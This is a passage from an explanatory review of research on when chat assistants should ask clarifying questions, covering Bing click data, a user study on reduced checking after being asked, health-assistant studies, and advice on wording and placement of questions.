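Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied clarifying questions on a much larger scale. Microsoft's search engine Bing had shown such questions 74.6 million times, each with two to five clickable answers. The researchers compared how often people clicked on different kinds, with 1.00 as the average:

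| Kind of search or question | Relative click rate |
|---|---|
| Search written as a full question | 1.58 |
| Other searches | 0.96 |
| Search on one subject with several aspects | 1.52 |
| Search with several separate meanings | 0.70 |
| Question with two answers to choose from | 0.95 |
| Question with three answers | 1.05 |
| Question with four or five answers | 1.03 |

The high rate for full questions is encouraging for chat assistants, since people often write to them in sentences. The number of answers made little difference.

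Zamani and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the low rate for searches with several separate meanings. One meaning is often much more common than the others, and the top result already covers it, so most people have no reason to click. In the decision rule, this means *p* is high and a question isn't worth much.

People sometimes engage with a question even when nearly all of them want the same thing. "What version of Windows are you looking for?" got a lot of clicks, though Windows 10 got more than ten times as many as any other version. The researchers think people had assumed one version and realized only after searching that there were others. Someone who asks about "statins" could easily be in the same position.

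Clicks are an imperfect guide to how people would treat a question in a chat. As *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out, people using a search engine can skip the question and go straight to the results. When an assistant asks before it answers, users have no results to skip to, so a bad question probably does more harm in a chat.

### Do questions make people less careful?

After telling an assistant what they want, people may assume that it has taken care of everything else. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each used an assistant to make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip.

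Every decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a preference that the person could choose. In one, the person was buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week, and they could either fit it themselves or pay someone to do it. The experiment worked like this:

1. The participant read the requirements, which stayed on the screen, and sent a request containing them.
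2. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options. The other half got no questions.
3. The assistant gave an answer of about 200 words, which the researchers had put together from prepared paragraphs. It followed any preferences the participant had given and chose the rest at random.
4. The participant accepted the answer unchanged or picked out parts to change and wrote what they would ask for.

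One of each participant's three answers was correct, and the other two broke a requirement. For example, a faulty answer about the lock might satisfy the person's wish to fit it themselves but include a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | Yes |
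| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty answers where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faulty answers where the person later said they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
| Feeling that the assistant understood their needs, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
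| Feeling that they needed to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

People liked being asked, but afterwards they spent less time on the assistant's answers and accepted more faulty ones. They didn't report trusting the assistant more in general.

The effect depended on where the fault was. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers and named the fault in 23% when it was in a part they had been asked about. When it was in the other part, they accepted 43% and named the fault in 37%, close to the 39% and 38% for people who were asked no questions. Being asked about the installation seems to have made people less likely to check it, with little effect on whether they caught mistakes elsewhere.

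#### How worrying is this?

Acceptance of correct answers rose by 15 percentage points and acceptance of faulty ones by 13, so people had become more willing to accept any answer but could still tell the two kinds apart about as well as before. Some of this increase is a benefit, because the answers suited people better. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%.

The rise from 39% to 52% also overstates how many more faults people missed, because some of the people who got no questions rejected a faulty answer over something else they disliked in it. The share who named the fault, a stricter measure, fell from 38% to 30%, which could be due to chance.

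Zheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two groups, so the combination of questions and tailored answers probably caused the differences. But the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a tailored answer. That would require a third group whose preferences the assistant already knew, for instance from an earlier conversation. People who had answered questions were also more familiar with the options, which could explain some of the faster reading.

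The decisions had no real consequences for the participants, who might check more carefully before paying for an actual lock. But the researchers chose faults that were relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement but only one noticed a wrong fact. Someone who asks about grapefruit juice has to worry about wrong facts and has no list of requirements to check them against.

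The questions in the experiment also never concerned the fact that turned out to be wrong. Asking about an underspecified category does settle something the answer depends on, but a similar mistake can still happen. Suppose a user in Germany says their contract promises six months' notice, and the assistant asks which country they work in. If the assistant then gives the German legal minimum without accounting for the contract, the user may accept the answer because it is clearly about Germany.

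We can add this risk to the decision rule. Suppose that one answer in ten contains such a fault and that being asked leads another 13 people in 100 to accept it. Using the harm of 5 assumed earlier for notice periods, this adds 0.1 × 0.13 × 5 = 0.065 to the loss from asking, raising it from 0.15 to about 0.22. Asking is still much better than giving the best guess with a stated assumption, which has a loss of 0.76. Where asking has only a small advantage, the added risk makes it harder to justify.

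Stating assumptions relies on users noticing the wrong ones. Even when they were asked no questions and had the requirements in front of them, people said they had noticed only half of the faults. The worked examples assumed that 70% to 90% of users would notice a wrong assumption. That may be too high, even though a short phrase such as "assuming you take simvastatin" should be easier to check than a 200-word plan.

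Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants check their own work more thoroughly in the parts they asked about. They also suggest showing users which requirements the assistant has checked, or asking users to compare the plan with their requirements before accepting it.

### Asking, assuming and listing compared

No published study seems to have compared the results of giving real users of a chat assistant a clarifying question, a stated assumption and a covering answer for the same request. Several studies compare two approaches or come close in other ways.

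In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues tested assistants on people's own health questions. In their first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked first, and one participant said it was more like talking to a doctor.

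But people may not want four turns of questions about grapefruit juice. A list of symptoms can have many causes, and a doctor would need to ask about them too, whereas the grapefruit question lacks only the name of a drug. In a second study, which included questions about treatments and known conditions, people who preferred an ordinary assistant tended to say they didn't need to narrow anything down and found its long answers comprehensive.

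The researchers then had 130 people try both an ordinary assistant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a version trained to ask questions, which showed its best answer so far in a column beside the conversation. People found the second version more helpful and better tailored to their situation. They had no clear preference about which was easier or more efficient to use, or which they would choose next time. The two versions differed in layout as well as in how much they asked, so it is unclear which change people liked. These ratings are also opinions, and Zheng and colleagues' results show that people can be happier with an answer without checking whether it is right.

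In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024), people compared two versions of a document they had requested, one written with their answers to the assistant's questions and one without. The results favoured asking, and people benefited more from open-ended or thought-provoking questions than from simple requests for information. They may therefore not much enjoy being asked "Which statin do you take?", even though the answer could keep them from harm.

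Timing may matter as well. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, *Ask Before or After?*, which found that clarifying questions can raise people's trust and confidence but also take more mental effort.

Covering answers, which respond to several possible meanings at once, have had the least attention. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to compare asking with assuming, and left covering answers out. It argues that each answer in a list is a separate assumption, so a list is equivalent to several wrong guesses and a right one. This makes sense if every answer is a long piece of code, but much less sense for three lines about statins, because the reader can see from the labels which line to use.

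A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give each participant a medicine box labelled with the name of a statin, have them ask an assistant about grapefruit juice, and randomly assign them one of the responses. They could then record whether each person made the right decision and how long it took. If some of the stated assumptions named the wrong drug, researchers could also measure *s*, the chance that people notice. Some participants should get no box, since real patients don't always have theirs with them.

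### What makes a question easy to answer?

| Request | Hard to answer | Easier to answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Translate this into Chinese" | "Do you need simplified or traditional characters?" | "Where do the people who will read this live?" |
| "Can I drink grapefruit juice with statins?" | "Does CYP3A4 break down your statin?" | "What does the label say?" |
| "How much notice must my employer give me?" | "Which jurisdiction governs your contract, and how long is your continuous service?" | "Which country do you work in?" |

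#### Offering the members as options

"Which Bellevue are you interested in?" was a good question partly because people could see the possible answers and click one. Users can also see from the options what kind of answer the assistant needs. A patient who sees "simvastatin", "atorvastatin" and "another statin" knows to look for a drug name, and may not have realised until then that the drugs differ.

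Asking about only one member of the category, such as simvastatin, is less useful because a "no" doesn't rule out the others, as in Rao and Daumé's Ubuntu example.

The list should leave room for people whose answer isn't on it, which an assistant can do by adding "something else" and "I'm not sure". Reviewers rated a sample of Bing's questions, together with their options, as good, fair or bad, and rated 86.5% fair. According to Zamani and colleagues, this was mostly because the reviewers could think of something a user might want that wasn't among the options.

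#### Using words the user knows

None of these studies compares familiar words with technical ones. The best evidence is indirect. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tend to ask for something a user can see, copy or do. "What does the label say?" is such a question, and it also works for someone who knows their medicine only by a brand name, because the assistant can look up which drug it contains.

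Reading from a label should also prevent some wrong answers. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered questions to help a system find a particular product, and 12–17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. The worked example about statins assumed that only 5% of patients would be wrong about which drug they take.

The Bing results suggest asking about the user's situation instead of the word they used. "What are you trying to do?" got several times as many clicks as "Which ... do you mean?" Bing used the two questions for different searches, so this isn't a fair test of the wording. Still, the result fits the earlier suggestion to ask where a letter's reader lives.

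#### Asking one thing at a time

Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research that found people have trouble giving a concise answer to a double-barrelled question, which asks for two things at once. If an assistant asks "Which statin do you take, and how much juice do you drink?" and the user replies "a glass a day", the assistant has to ask about the drug again.

An assistant can still ask more than one question in a message. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study answered two questions for each decision and generally didn't find it much effort, though each question covered one choice and had two options. People in the product study answered 11 to 21 questions on average, but some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant.

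Assistants can easily ask too many questions. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions on AmbigQA fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But its redundant questions, which it had already asked or the user had already answered, rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions or redundant questions fell from 32% to 25%.

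The researchers found that when models asked unnecessary questions, they often asked users to confirm what the models had already understood correctly, split a settled point into smaller and smaller ones, or questioned details that were in the original request. A model that has been told "simvastatin" doesn't need to ask "So you take simvastatin, is that right?" It can start its answer with "With simvastatin," and the user will see what it understood.

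A prompt that warned GPT-5.4 against mistakes like these raised the share of conversations without mistakes to 39%. But simulated users can't show how much each mistake would annoy a person.

#### Answering the part that doesn't depend on the reply

An assistant can often say something useful before it knows which member the user means. For grapefruit juice, it could write:

> Some statins interact with grapefruit juice, so avoid it until we've checked yours. What does the label say?

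Users who never reply still have the safe advice. In the worked example, asking had an expected loss of 0.30, of which 0.20 came from users who got no answer because they didn't reply. If the safe advice is worth half as much to them as a full answer, the loss from asking falls to 0.20. Listing the statins still has a lower loss, at 0.12, but the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.08.

The part before the question has to be short, or people will miss the question. In Sayres and colleagues' second study, one assistant wrote long answers with questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Only one person in ten answered any of the questions directly. Some people didn't notice them, and others didn't think they had to answer. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

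Later versions always put the questions in the same place. In the last study, where the answer had its own column, people replied to the assistant's questions much more often than they did with the ordinary assistant, which rarely asked any. The researchers had also tried hiding the answer behind a button, but everyone preferred it visible, and some people hadn't realised the button would open it.
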